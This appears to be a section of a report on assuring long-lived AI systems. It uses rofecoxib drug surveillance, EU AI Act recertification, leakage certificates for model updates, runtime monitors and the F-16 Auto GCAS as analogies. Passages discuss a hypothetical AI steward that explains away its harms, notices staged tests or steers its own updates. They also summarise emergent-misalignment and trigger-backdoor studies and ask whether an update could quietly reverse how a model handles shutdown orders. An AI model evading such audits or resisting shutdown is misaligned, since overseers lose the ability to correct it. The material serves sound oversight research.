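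Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000. The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib had done no harm. VIGOR could not show whether naproxen had protected the heart or rofecoxib had harmed it, because the trial had no placebo group. Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in 2004 that arthritis patients without pain relief would have suffered and left the trial. ICH had noted in 1995 that a trial comparing two active drugs cannot directly show how often an event happens without either.

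If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, and nobody had established that it prevented any. But those percentages amount to only about 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, so chance could have exaggerated the gap. The published data were also incomplete or wrong in places. In December 2005, *Expression of Concern*, by the *New England Journal of Medicine* editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), reported inaccuracies that cast doubt on some of the article's conclusions.

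In April 2002, 22 months after receiving the results, the FDA approved a new label. The label described the higher risk compared with naproxen and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose tested in VIGOR. It also included 14 months of data from a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's disease, which showed no increase in risk. Several studies of medical records followed, many sponsored by Merck or by the maker of a competing drug. Some found a higher risk, mainly at 50 mg, and others did not. Kweder testified that such studies are hard to interpret because smoking, diabetes and many other things also cause heart attacks, and that the FDA was relying on long placebo-controlled trials to settle the question.

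Merck began the APPROVe trial in 2000 to find out whether rofecoxib prevented colon polyps. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, of the 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment, a longer period than the Alzheimer's data on the label covered. The trial's independent monitoring board halted it, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide at the end of September 2004.

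Kweder credited the FDA for insisting that Merck's trials monitor patients' hearts carefully. That is partly fair, but over four years passed between VIGOR and the withdrawal. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) report that more than 80 million people took the drug while it was on sale, and mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The second figure is probably too high because it applies the excess risk in APPROVe to every user, and many people took rofecoxib only when they were in pain.

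### Why doctors' reports came too late

After approving a drug, regulators relied mainly on spontaneous reporting for evidence, and largely still do. Doctors, patients and companies report harm that they suspect a drug has caused. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

Analysts can't tell from the reports alone how many people took a drug, so they compare the share of its reports that mention a particular problem with the share for other drugs. This is called disproportionality analysis. In the invented example below, 5% of the reports about drug X mention a heart attack, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs.

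| | Reports of heart attack | Other reports | Share that mention heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 990 | 98,010 | 1% |

The ratio is 5, which is high enough for analysts to investigate. If doctors reported only 10% of all events, the ratio would still be 5, but it would be based on only five heart attacks. Selective under-reporting changes the ratio itself. If doctors attributed most heart attacks to age and reported 10 with drug X instead of 50, the ratio would fall to about 1 and the signal would disappear. If headlines then prompted 500 heart attack reports, the ratio would rise to about 34, even though the drug was no more dangerous than before.

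Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's database, which gathers reports from more than 100 countries, for reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. The first report naming the drug as the suspect arrived in the last quarter of 2003. Reports pairing the drug with heart attacks crossed the usual threshold for a signal a year later, just after the drug was withdrawn, and the figure kept climbing until 2006. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal. Patadia and colleagues think that publicity, and possibly lawyers, prompted the late reports. When a seventy-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, a doctor has little reason to suspect the painkiller until somebody else raises the possibility.

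### Whether health records could have revealed it sooner

In active surveillance, analysts search medical or insurance records that exist for other purposes. The records show who took a drug, who did not and what happened to both groups, so the method does not depend on anyone suspecting that the drug caused harm. The FDA created its Sentinel system to do this in 2008, partly in response to rofecoxib, and by 2016 the system held data on 178 million health plan members.

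Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested what such records could have shown at the time. They studied adults in a large British general practice database who had been prescribed rofecoxib at least once between May 1999 and September 2004. They counted each patient's first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and analyzed the records in two ways.

In a nested case-control study, researchers match everyone in a defined group who suffered the event with similar members who did not. Here they matched 3,218 cases with 10,745 controls by age, sex, medical practice and date. All had taken rofecoxib at some point, so the study compared current users, whose last prescription was at most three months old, with past users, who had stopped more than six months earlier. Current users made up 42% of the cases and 37% of the controls. After adjustment for smoking, other illnesses and other medicines, current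 use was associated with an 18% higher risk.

A case-crossover study uses only people who suffered the event and compares each person with their own past, so factors that stay constant in a person, such as genes or long-standing illness, cancel out. The researchers checked whether each patient was taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event, skipped the three months before that, and then checked up to four earlier three-month periods. Patients were on the drug in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones, which gave an adjusted ratio of 1.83. The method suits exposures that come and go and harms that begin suddenly.

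To find the earliest possible warning, they repeated both analyses on the first year of data, then the first two years, and so on. The case-crossover study gave a signal after two years, with a ratio of 3.94 and a 95% interval from 1.88 to 8.25. The case-control study needed three years, when its ratio was 1.46 and the interval ran from 1.18 to 1.81. Its estimate after two years had been almost the same, 1.48, but the interval was wider and included 1, the value for no effect.

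The faster method probably benefited from a bias. Doctors were prescribing more and more rofecoxib in those first two years, so patients were more likely to be taking it in a later period than an earlier one, even if it was harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates the result, and the ratio fell by more than half once they included all the data. A case-time-control study corrects for this by measuring the same trend in people who did not have the event. Moslemzadeh and colleagues summarize a 2025 study of Danish records by Abbasi and colleagues, which found that this design could have revealed the risk of heart attack after a year and a half, compared with three and a half years for a conventional comparison of users with non-users. Patadia and colleagues reported a signal as early as the third quarter of 2000 in databases covering 30 million Europeans, but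 their method did not correct for differences between users and non-users. They also warned that getting access to such data can take up to a year.

All these researchers already knew which drug to study and which harm to look for. A regulator in 2001 would have had to watch many drugs for many possible harms at once. If it used 95% intervals to check 1,000 pairs of a drug and a harm the drug doesn't cause, about 25 would look dangerous by chance at each check, and somebody would have to investigate every one.

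A signal in 2001 would not have been the first, because VIGOR had already produced one. The records might still have been valuable because they allowed a comparison between people taking rofecoxib and people not taking it. A protective effect of naproxen could not easily have explained a signal from that comparison, so it would have undermined the benign explanation of VIGOR three years before APPROVe did.

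### How often regulators act after approval

Approved drugs commonly turn out to need a new warning or a withdrawal, and rofecoxib is an extreme case. Three studies indicate roughly how often this happens.

Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports an analysis by Nicholas Downing and colleagues of new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Downing's team followed the drugs for a median of 11.7 years. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on indirect signs of benefit. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted drug withdrawals in Canada.

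| Drugs | What the researchers counted | Drugs affected | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new US medicines, approved 2001–2010 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings (the strongest kind) and FDA safety communications | 71 (32%) | 3 |
| 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | The same, plus less serious new warnings | 36 (69%) | 2 |
| 528 new Canadian drugs, approved 1990–2009 | Withdrawals only | 22 (4%) | 22 |

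Safety problems look twice as common among the cancer drugs, perhaps mostly because their count includes less serious warnings. Without those warnings, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) would qualify, though over a shorter period. In both American studies, most of the later actions were warnings, and withdrawals were rare.

These rates also depend on how closely anyone looks for harm. Among the cancer drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, 12 of 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required those analyses for the drugs that worried it most, but closer study probably also found more harm. Years on the market are only modest evidence that a drug is safe. The median Canadian withdrawal came after three and a half years, but synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment, had been approved for over 21 years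 when regulators withdrew it over a cancer risk. Half of the withdrawn drugs had never had a serious safety warning before withdrawal.

### Many patients, one steward

Drug surveillance applies reasonably well to an AI product with millions of users. A developer can give a new version to some users first and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. If the developer assigns the versions at random, the comparison is better than most that drug regulators get after approval.

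When a single AI system governs a whole society, there is no comparison group. The same problem has limited the surveillance of ordinary medicines in Korea, which required manufacturers to follow patients after approval. The studies reviewed in *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* had no comparison groups, so they could not show whether patients fared worse than they would have without the drug.

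The obvious substitute is to compare the society with its own past. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (*The Tell-Tale Heart*, 2007) did this for rofecoxib using admissions to two Boston hospitals, without knowing which patients had taken the drug. They kept a running total of how far each month's heart-attack admissions departed from the 1997–1998 rate, and set the alarm threshold to produce about one false alarm every 50 months. The alarm first went off in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. Heart-attack admissions were 18.5% higher while the drug was on sale, and the excess disappeared within a month of its withdrawal.

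The effect is too large for rofecoxib alone to explain. American pharmacies dispensed about 25 million rofecoxib prescriptions in 2001. If each lasted a month, about two million people were taking the drug at any one time, less than 1% of the population. Even if it doubled their risk, and allowing for their age and a similar drug on sale at the same time, it could hardly have raised the whole population's rate by 18.5%. Something else had probably changed in Boston too. Brownstein and colleagues checked three other diagnoses and found no matching trend, and they offered their method only as support for an existing suspicion. Their evidence was stronger because the drug was withdrawn and they could see the rate fall again. A society could not easily remove its AI steward for a year to get the same evidence.

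A long clean record would not prove much either. If a steward governs for thirty years without a catastrophe, and each year counts as one independent trial, the risk could still be as high as about 10% a year by the rule of three. Millions of good routine decisions would be better evidence of how the steward handles routine decisions, but weak evidence of how it would handle a war or a challenge to its own authority.

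Overseers could create comparisons by introducing the steward region by region or by leaving a random share of decisions to people. This would work where each decision has its own outcome, as with hospital beds or building permits, but not for a currency or a constitution, because a country cannot have two versions at once. It would also miss effects that reach everyone, such as officials losing the ability to govern without help.

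Everyone agrees that a heart attack is a harm, and doctors can diagnose one within hours. A steward's errors might instead slow growth or gradually narrow the choices people think they have, and citizens would disagree about whether these were errors at all. A randomized trial had found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib, yet the benign explanation persisted for four years. A steward could offer explanations at least as plausible as Merck's for harms that are much harder to measure.

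Finally, rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so each year of use added evidence about the same product, and surveillance uncovered a fault that had been there at approval. AI developers replace their models in much less than five years, and regulators have had to write separate rules for medical devices that contain AI. If a signal takes two or three years to emerge, as it did in the British records, it may concern a version that nobody uses anymore.

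## Recertifying a language model after each update

Each time a developer updates a language model, somebody has to decide whether the old certificate still covers it. Regulators in the United States and Europe take a similar approach, in which the developer says in advance what it will change, and an update that goes beyond those changes may need a new approval.

### When an update makes a new system

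In the United States, the maker of a medical device that contains AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. Under the FDA's framework, as described in *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), the maker lists the kinds of change it expects to make, sets out the methods and controls it will use to make them safely, and monitors how the device performs in use. For example, the maker of software that finds tumors might plan to retrain it on images from newer scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumors as before. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

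The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing and medicine. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". This means a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Even a new operating system might qualify, according to *Recital 128*. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

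Under both regimes, an approval can therefore cover versions that nobody has built yet. How many it covers depends on how the provider describes its plans. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls this a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment leaves fewer changes to reassess later. The paper's publisher, CERRE, is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for junior jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could change its accuracy for different groups of people. It might adjust the scoring weights through a menu the vendor provides,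 without changing the code or the training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one.

Updating one system can also change how others behave. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' surgical risk, and two others use that score, one to advise on anesthetic doses and the other to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it within the declared plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two now receive scores unlike those they were tested on, and the ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Patients may face different risks although no single system has had a substantial modification.

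The rule fits general-purpose systems poorly because most of them never had a conformity assessment to compare against. CERRE adds that a system able to plan and use tools might take on a high-risk task without anyone deciding to use it for that. A steward could acquire much of its authority this way without any update.

Even a permitted update can leave users unable to tell why the same input now produces a different output, a problem Ferrario and Hatherley call "update opacity". A doctor who has learned when to distrust a diagnostic system may keep applying those lessons to a version with different weaknesses. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system, since users would soon stop reading notices if they received one for every update.

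### Expiry dates and the European delay

Article 44 of the AI Act also limits how long a certificate from an outside assessor is valid, to at most five years for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and four years for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. The assessor can renew the certificate after a reassessment, and must suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer complies and the provider does not correct the problem in time.

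But most uses on that list don't involve an outside assessor. Article 43 provides for one only in biometrics, such as face recognition, and even there some providers may assess themselves. For hiring, education, policing, public benefits and the courts, the provider does its own assessment and receives no certificate that could expire. Renewal every four years might therefore apply to a face recognition system but not to one that decides who receives public benefits. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses. Until it does, the law's only expiry date will not apply to many of the decisions a society might hand to a steward.

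Article 72 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk requirements, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that the delay does not extend to Articles 43, 44 and 72. These articles have formally applied since August 2, 2026, but they can have little effect until the requirements apply, because there is nothing yet to assess or monitor compliance with.

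Systems already on the market have longer to comply. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption gives other providers a reason to avoid significant changes, including some that would make a system safer.

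TS 104 008, a technical specification from the European standards organization ETSI, offers a more continuous alternative. As Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes it, the provider first turns its legal and other obligations into measurable requirements with thresholds. Reassessment then starts on a schedule or after an event, such as a model update, a shift in the incoming data or an anomaly in performance. Software gathers logs, test results and data samples, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The provider can review the results itself or give outside auditors direct access to them.

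This approach combines several regimes from the first section and should catch a system that gets worse at something the provider measures. But a new version can pass every threshold and still behave differently in ways that no metric covers. Declared changes raise the same problem, because a regulator who exempts them needs some evidence that the update changed nothing else.

### Declaring an update before training it

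Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to produce that evidence. Before training, the developer commits to a "declared change envelope", a region of inputs on which the update may change the model's decisions. The region might be all medical questions. The developer publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. After training, the old and new models receive the same stream of inputs, and the auditor counts the decisions that differ outside the region. The rate at which this happens is the update's leakage:

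leakage = P(old and new decisions differ | the input is outside the region)

The auditor does not need to know which decisions are correct, so the test can use ordinary, unlabeled traffic. The developer has to commit to the region first, because otherwise they could draw it around whatever had changed and report no leakage. A region that covers all inputs would also have no leakage, so Usama and Qadir require every certificate to state how much of the traffic the region covers.

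Simpler checks do not measure the same thing. A limit on the total share of decisions that change would reject useful updates. One update in the study changed 23.7% of the decisions in its region, which covered 8.9% of the traffic, so it would have changed 2.1% of all decisions even with no leakage. Accuracy is also a poor guide because new mistakes and new correct answers can cancel out.

### A test that permits constant checking

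An ordinary statistical test becomes unreliable if the auditor stops as soon as there seems to be enough evidence. A 5% error rate assumes that the auditor checks the result once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result makes it more likely that a bad update will pass by chance. Usama and Qadir simulated updates with leakage exactly at a 2% limit, which should fail. An auditor who recalculated a standard bound every five samples wrongly certified 33% of them.

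An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops. One of the tests in the study works like a bet against the claim that leakage is at least ε, say 2%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and picks a lower rate q, say 1%. Each unchanged decision multiplies the stake by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), about 1.01, and each changed decision multiplies it by q/ε, here 0.5. If leakage is exactly ε, the average multiplier is

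ε · (q/ε) + (1 − ε) · (1 − q)/(1 − ε) = q + (1 − q) = 1

The bet is fair if leakage is exactly 2%, and the auditor loses on average if it is higher. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that a stake in a fair or losing bet has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The auditor can therefore watch the stake continuously and issue the certificate when it reaches that level, with at most a 5% chance of certifying an update that leaks 2% or more.

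In this example, a single changed decision halves the stake, and the auditor needs about 68 unchanged ones to win it back. Nobody knows the best q in advance, so Usama and Qadir divide the stake among ten values from 0 to 1.8%. An update with no leakage then passes after 172 samples, while any valid test would need at least about 149. The guarantee holds only if the samples are independent draws from the traffic the certificate covers and nobody used them to train or choose the update. If the traffic changes, the auditor needs new samples.

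### How far ordinary updates spread

Usama and Qadir tested their method on about 34,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. Their main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small and freely downloadable. For most updates they used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The medical and legal updates each used 2,000 questions from their field. The policy update taught the model to file science and technology news under business, as a company might want for its own records.

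Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that these updates changed were inside the declared region. The medical update on Qwen changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% on everything else. Even without an update, grouping the questions into different batches can change decisions by slightly altering rounding, but this affected fewer than 1% of decisions on either model. Outside its region, the medical update switched 7.7% of decisions between right and wrong, but an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have seen just a 1.1 percentage point improvement.

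The policy update spread furthest because its training examples always listed business as option C and science and technology as option D. Part of what the model learned was to prefer C, and over 80% of the decisions that changed outside the region changed to C. Shuffling the options cut leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. The declaration described the intended rule accurately, but the model also learned a second rule from the examples.

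Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely tracked how much the update had changed the model's answer probabilities outside the region, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Anchoring limits this change by adding a training penalty whenever the new model's answer probabilities differ from the old model's on a sample of ordinary prompts. The table shows leakage without anchoring and with anchoring at the strength that gave each update its best certificate.

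| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 1.4% | 15.9% | 2.5% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 1.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |

None of the ordinary updates in the table received a certificate, even at a 5% limit. All six anchored updates did, after 200 to 1,750 samples, and newly trained versions passed again on questions Usama and Qadir had held back. Familiar remedies, such as training for less time or scaling the update down, left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Anchoring also worked on Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters, but on a third model, Mistral-7B, it usually did not work well enough for a certificate.

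Reinforcement learning on math problems was an exception among the ordinary methods. On the two main models, it leaked only 0.8% to 2.0% on multiple-choice questions and received certificates without anchoring, but it barely improved their math. All the updates in the study were small and single-purpose. A major new version of a commercial model involves far more training, and nobody knows whether anchoring could contain the effects.

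Anchoring holds the new model to the old one's decisions whether or not they were right, so it suppresses accidental improvements as well as accidental damage. On Qwen, it also removed part of the small gain that the medical update was meant to bring.

### Adding up many updates

For a long-lived system, the total change over many updates matters more than the leakage from any single update. Usama and Qadir applied the medical, legal and policy updates in sequence, followed by an update that taught the model 400 deliberately false facts mixed with 400 true ones. They then compared the final model with the original.

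| After four updates | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Drift outside all declared regions, ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Drift outside all declared regions, anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |

Adding the limits certified for each update gives a limit on total drift outside all the declared regions, because at least one update must have changed any decision that differs between the original and latest models. For the anchored sequence, this sum gave certified limits of 12.0% on Qwen and 17.6% on Llama. Comparing the final model directly with the original gave much tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%.

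Auditors of a long-lived system therefore have good reason to keep a working copy of the version they first certified. If they instead added up an allowance of 5% for each update, the total would reach 100% after twenty updates, which is less than two years for a system updated monthly. Comparing each new version directly with the original avoids that problem, but the declared regions also accumulate. The four in this experiment together covered about 41% of the questions. After some decades of updates, nearly every kind of decision might fall in a region declared at some point, and a certificate of no drift outside those regions would cover very little.

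### Where the certificate runs out

The results so far concern choices among fixed options, but Usama and Qadir also tested 2,000 open-ended chat prompts, using another language model to judge whether two answers had the same substance. Re-batching the unchanged model altered the substance of 21.4% of answers on Qwen and 11.4% on Llama, because a tiny rounding difference early in a long answer can change the rest of it. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51% of answers, and anchored updates changed 23% to 40%. No updated version could earn a certificate at 5% or even 10%, and neither could the unchanged model.

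Software that gives identical results regardless of how requests are batched might remove much of this noise. Until then, the method works better for a steward that approves permits than for one that drafts laws or negotiates treaties.

Answers in a small category can also reverse completely with little effect on the average. One anchored update on Qwen had only 5.3% leakage overall but changed about nine in ten answers to a group of questions closely related to its training facts. If one in 10,000 of a steward's decisions concerns an order to shut down, an update that reversed all of those decisions would add 0.01 percentage points to leakage, far less than re-batching does.

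Usama and Qadir recommend separate certificates for categories that matter. With this test and a 2% limit, a separate certificate for shutdown orders would require at least 172 such orders, even if the update changed none of the responses. Ordinary traffic would be unlikely to include that many, so auditors would have to stage them, and a capable system might notice that they were staged.

### When narrow training changes a model's values

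The update that taught false facts shows that a small amount of training can change a model's answers well outside the declared region. When Usama and Qadir left out the true facts and trained Qwen on the 400 false ones alone, it learned to avoid the answers it would previously have given. Its accuracy outside the declared region fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from random guessing.

Betley and colleagues found a more worrying case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The resulting model also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions selected to bring out this behaviour, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave none. An expanded version of the study, published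 in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

The effect seems to depend largely on the apparent intention in the training examples. Training on the same code did not produce it when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. An inspector who looked only at the code could not have told the two updates apart.

This is value drift as the first section defines it, and it came from an update that a developer could truthfully have declared as a change to coding. Not every narrow update causes such drift. Usama and Qadir's medical update changed only 1.4% to 2.1% of decisions about whether to refuse an unsafe request, and re-batching alone changed up to 1%. Still, a developer cannot assume that an update on an unrelated subject will leave a model's values unchanged.

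A leakage test would probably have denied a certificate to Betley's model, since its answers changed on questions far from code. But the change appeared in open-ended answers, where the test also denies certificates to harmless updates. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Ordinary traffic would almost never include the trigger, so an auditor who sampled that traffic would find no misaligned answers. When a model's answers provide so little evidence, it might help to examine its internal activity for signs of changed character (discussed in the section on monitors).

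### Who declares the change

Even a perfect leakage certificate would compare a system only with its predecessor. In the first section's toy model, it can lower λ, the rate of drift, but it cannot raise p, the chance that the system was sound initially. If the original had bad values, an anchored update would tend to preserve them. The certificate also does not show whether the changes inside the declared region were good. For example, an update to a steward's policy on policing could stay entirely within its region and still be disastrous.

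The method needs an operator who decides when the system changes, declares each change truthfully and keeps the old version for comparison. Memory already makes the method harder to apply, because a system's notes can alter its decisions without any training run to declare. If someone had kept a copy of the system from the day of certification, an auditor could still compare the current system with it.

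A system that designs its own updates is a harder case because it could choose the region, write the declaration and train its successor. The published hash would prove that nobody had moved the region afterwards, but it would not show whether the choice served the operator's purposes or the system's own. Theorems about self-modifying systems, which a later section covers, try to remove the need for an outside operator, but the leakage test still needs one who can reject an update that fails.

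## Runtime verification: checking behaviour against written rules

Runtime verification automatically checks a system's recorded behaviour against a formally written rule while the system is in use, whereas a leakage test compares a new version of a system with an old one. The rule applies to whichever version is running, so retraining does not make it obsolete. How much the check can detect depends on the rule's wording.

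### From a rule to a verdict

Suppose a society orders its steward to return every emergency power within 30 days. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the rule looks roughly like this:

always (steward takes a power → within 30 days, steward returns that power)

Software can turn such a formula into a monitor, a small program that reads a log of events in order and gives a verdict after each one. The verdict is "violated" if no later events could make the formula true, "satisfied" if no later events could make it false, and "undecided" otherwise.

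| Day | Event in the log | Curfew power | Requisition power | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steward takes the power to impose curfews | Undecided | | Undecided |
| 5 | Steward takes the power to requisition buildings | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 20 | Steward returns the requisition power | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 31 | Daily clock entry, curfew power still not returned | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
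| 33 | Steward returns the curfew power | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |

If the steward had returned the curfew power on day 29, the verdict on the whole rule would still be "undecided", because the steward might later take another power and keep it. An "always" rule can become satisfied only if it covers a limited period, such as a ten-year term.

The clock entry on day 31 matters because *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) treats an obligation as complete only when an event arrives with a timestamp past the deadline. If the log stopped on day 20, a monitor built this way would return "undecided" forever. The society would need a clock outside the steward's control that adds an entry every day.

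The 30-day rule is a safety property, which means that any violation shows up in a finite record and nothing later can undo it. If the drafters had left out the deadline and required only that the steward eventually return every emergency power, the rule would be a liveness property. Every finite record has some continuation that satisfies a liveness property, so no finite record can prove a violation. A steward that had kept a power for forty years would not have broken the rule, since it might return the power the next day.

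A finite record can confirm some liveness properties. For example, "The steward will eventually hold an election" is satisfied on the day of the first election. But no finite record can confirm that the steward eventually returns every power, because it could always take another. A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further finite series of events would settle whether it holds. The election rule and the 30-day rule are monitorable, but the rule that the steward eventually returns every power is not.

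Drafters can usually make a duty monitorable by adding a deadline, and Lanotte's rules all have one. But somebody must set the deadline in advance, and a real emergency may last a day longer than it allows.

A monitor checks only what the system does, while a proof (covered in a later section) applies to the whole program before it runs. A monitor's verdict may also come too late. When the society learns on day 31 that the steward has kept the curfew power, the steward can still use it.

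### Stepping in before the violation

Runtime assurance adds a way to intervene before harm occurs. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

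*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a general design. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, normally operates the system. A monitor checks where that controller's commands are leading, and a backup controller takes over when they would become unsafe.

The monitor cannot simply wait for a rule to be broken. Imagine a car heading for a wall at speed v, with distance d left and maximum braking a. It can stop in time only if

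v² ≤ 2ad

A car 100 meters from a wall that can brake at 8 meters per second squared can stop in time from 40 meters per second, but not from 45. At 45, a crash is inevitable even though the car has not hit anything yet. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within the situations from which it can still stop in time, which are only some of those in which it has not yet crashed.

At each step, the monitor predicts where the primary controller's next command would take the system, then simulates the backup maneuver from that point. If the maneuver would still succeed, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over. If the predictions are accurate and recovery is possible at the start, it remains possible at every later step, whatever the primary controller does.

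This procedure does not depend on how the primary controller works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can replace that controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. This is an advantage over certifying each new version of a model, because the certificate covers a monitor and a backup that stay the same through updates. However, they warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

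Auto GCAS applies the method to a pilot. The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. If the path enters that margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Earlier systems acted at a preset altitude, which may be too low in a fast, steep dive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-16 version has only this maneuver, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

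### Why collision avoidance came third

The designers ranked their requirements for Auto GCAS in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refueling, or when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, with collision prevention last, proved critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

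The developers therefore needed a definition of a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run, they rated its timing and their anxiety. The developers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time left is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

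### The service record

By the fall of 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The Air Force began fielding the system in late 2014. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the company's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Lockheed gave the same figures, as minimums, when it announced a contract to equip Israeli F-16s with the system. The US Navy is to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

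The Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 lives between 1992 and 2004 when pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, according to figures in DefenceTalk. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Losses on this scale make a dozen saves plausible. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but a count of saves cannot test the 98% figure because it omits the crashes the system failed to prevent. The count also does not show how often the system has pulled up without reason in ordinary service.

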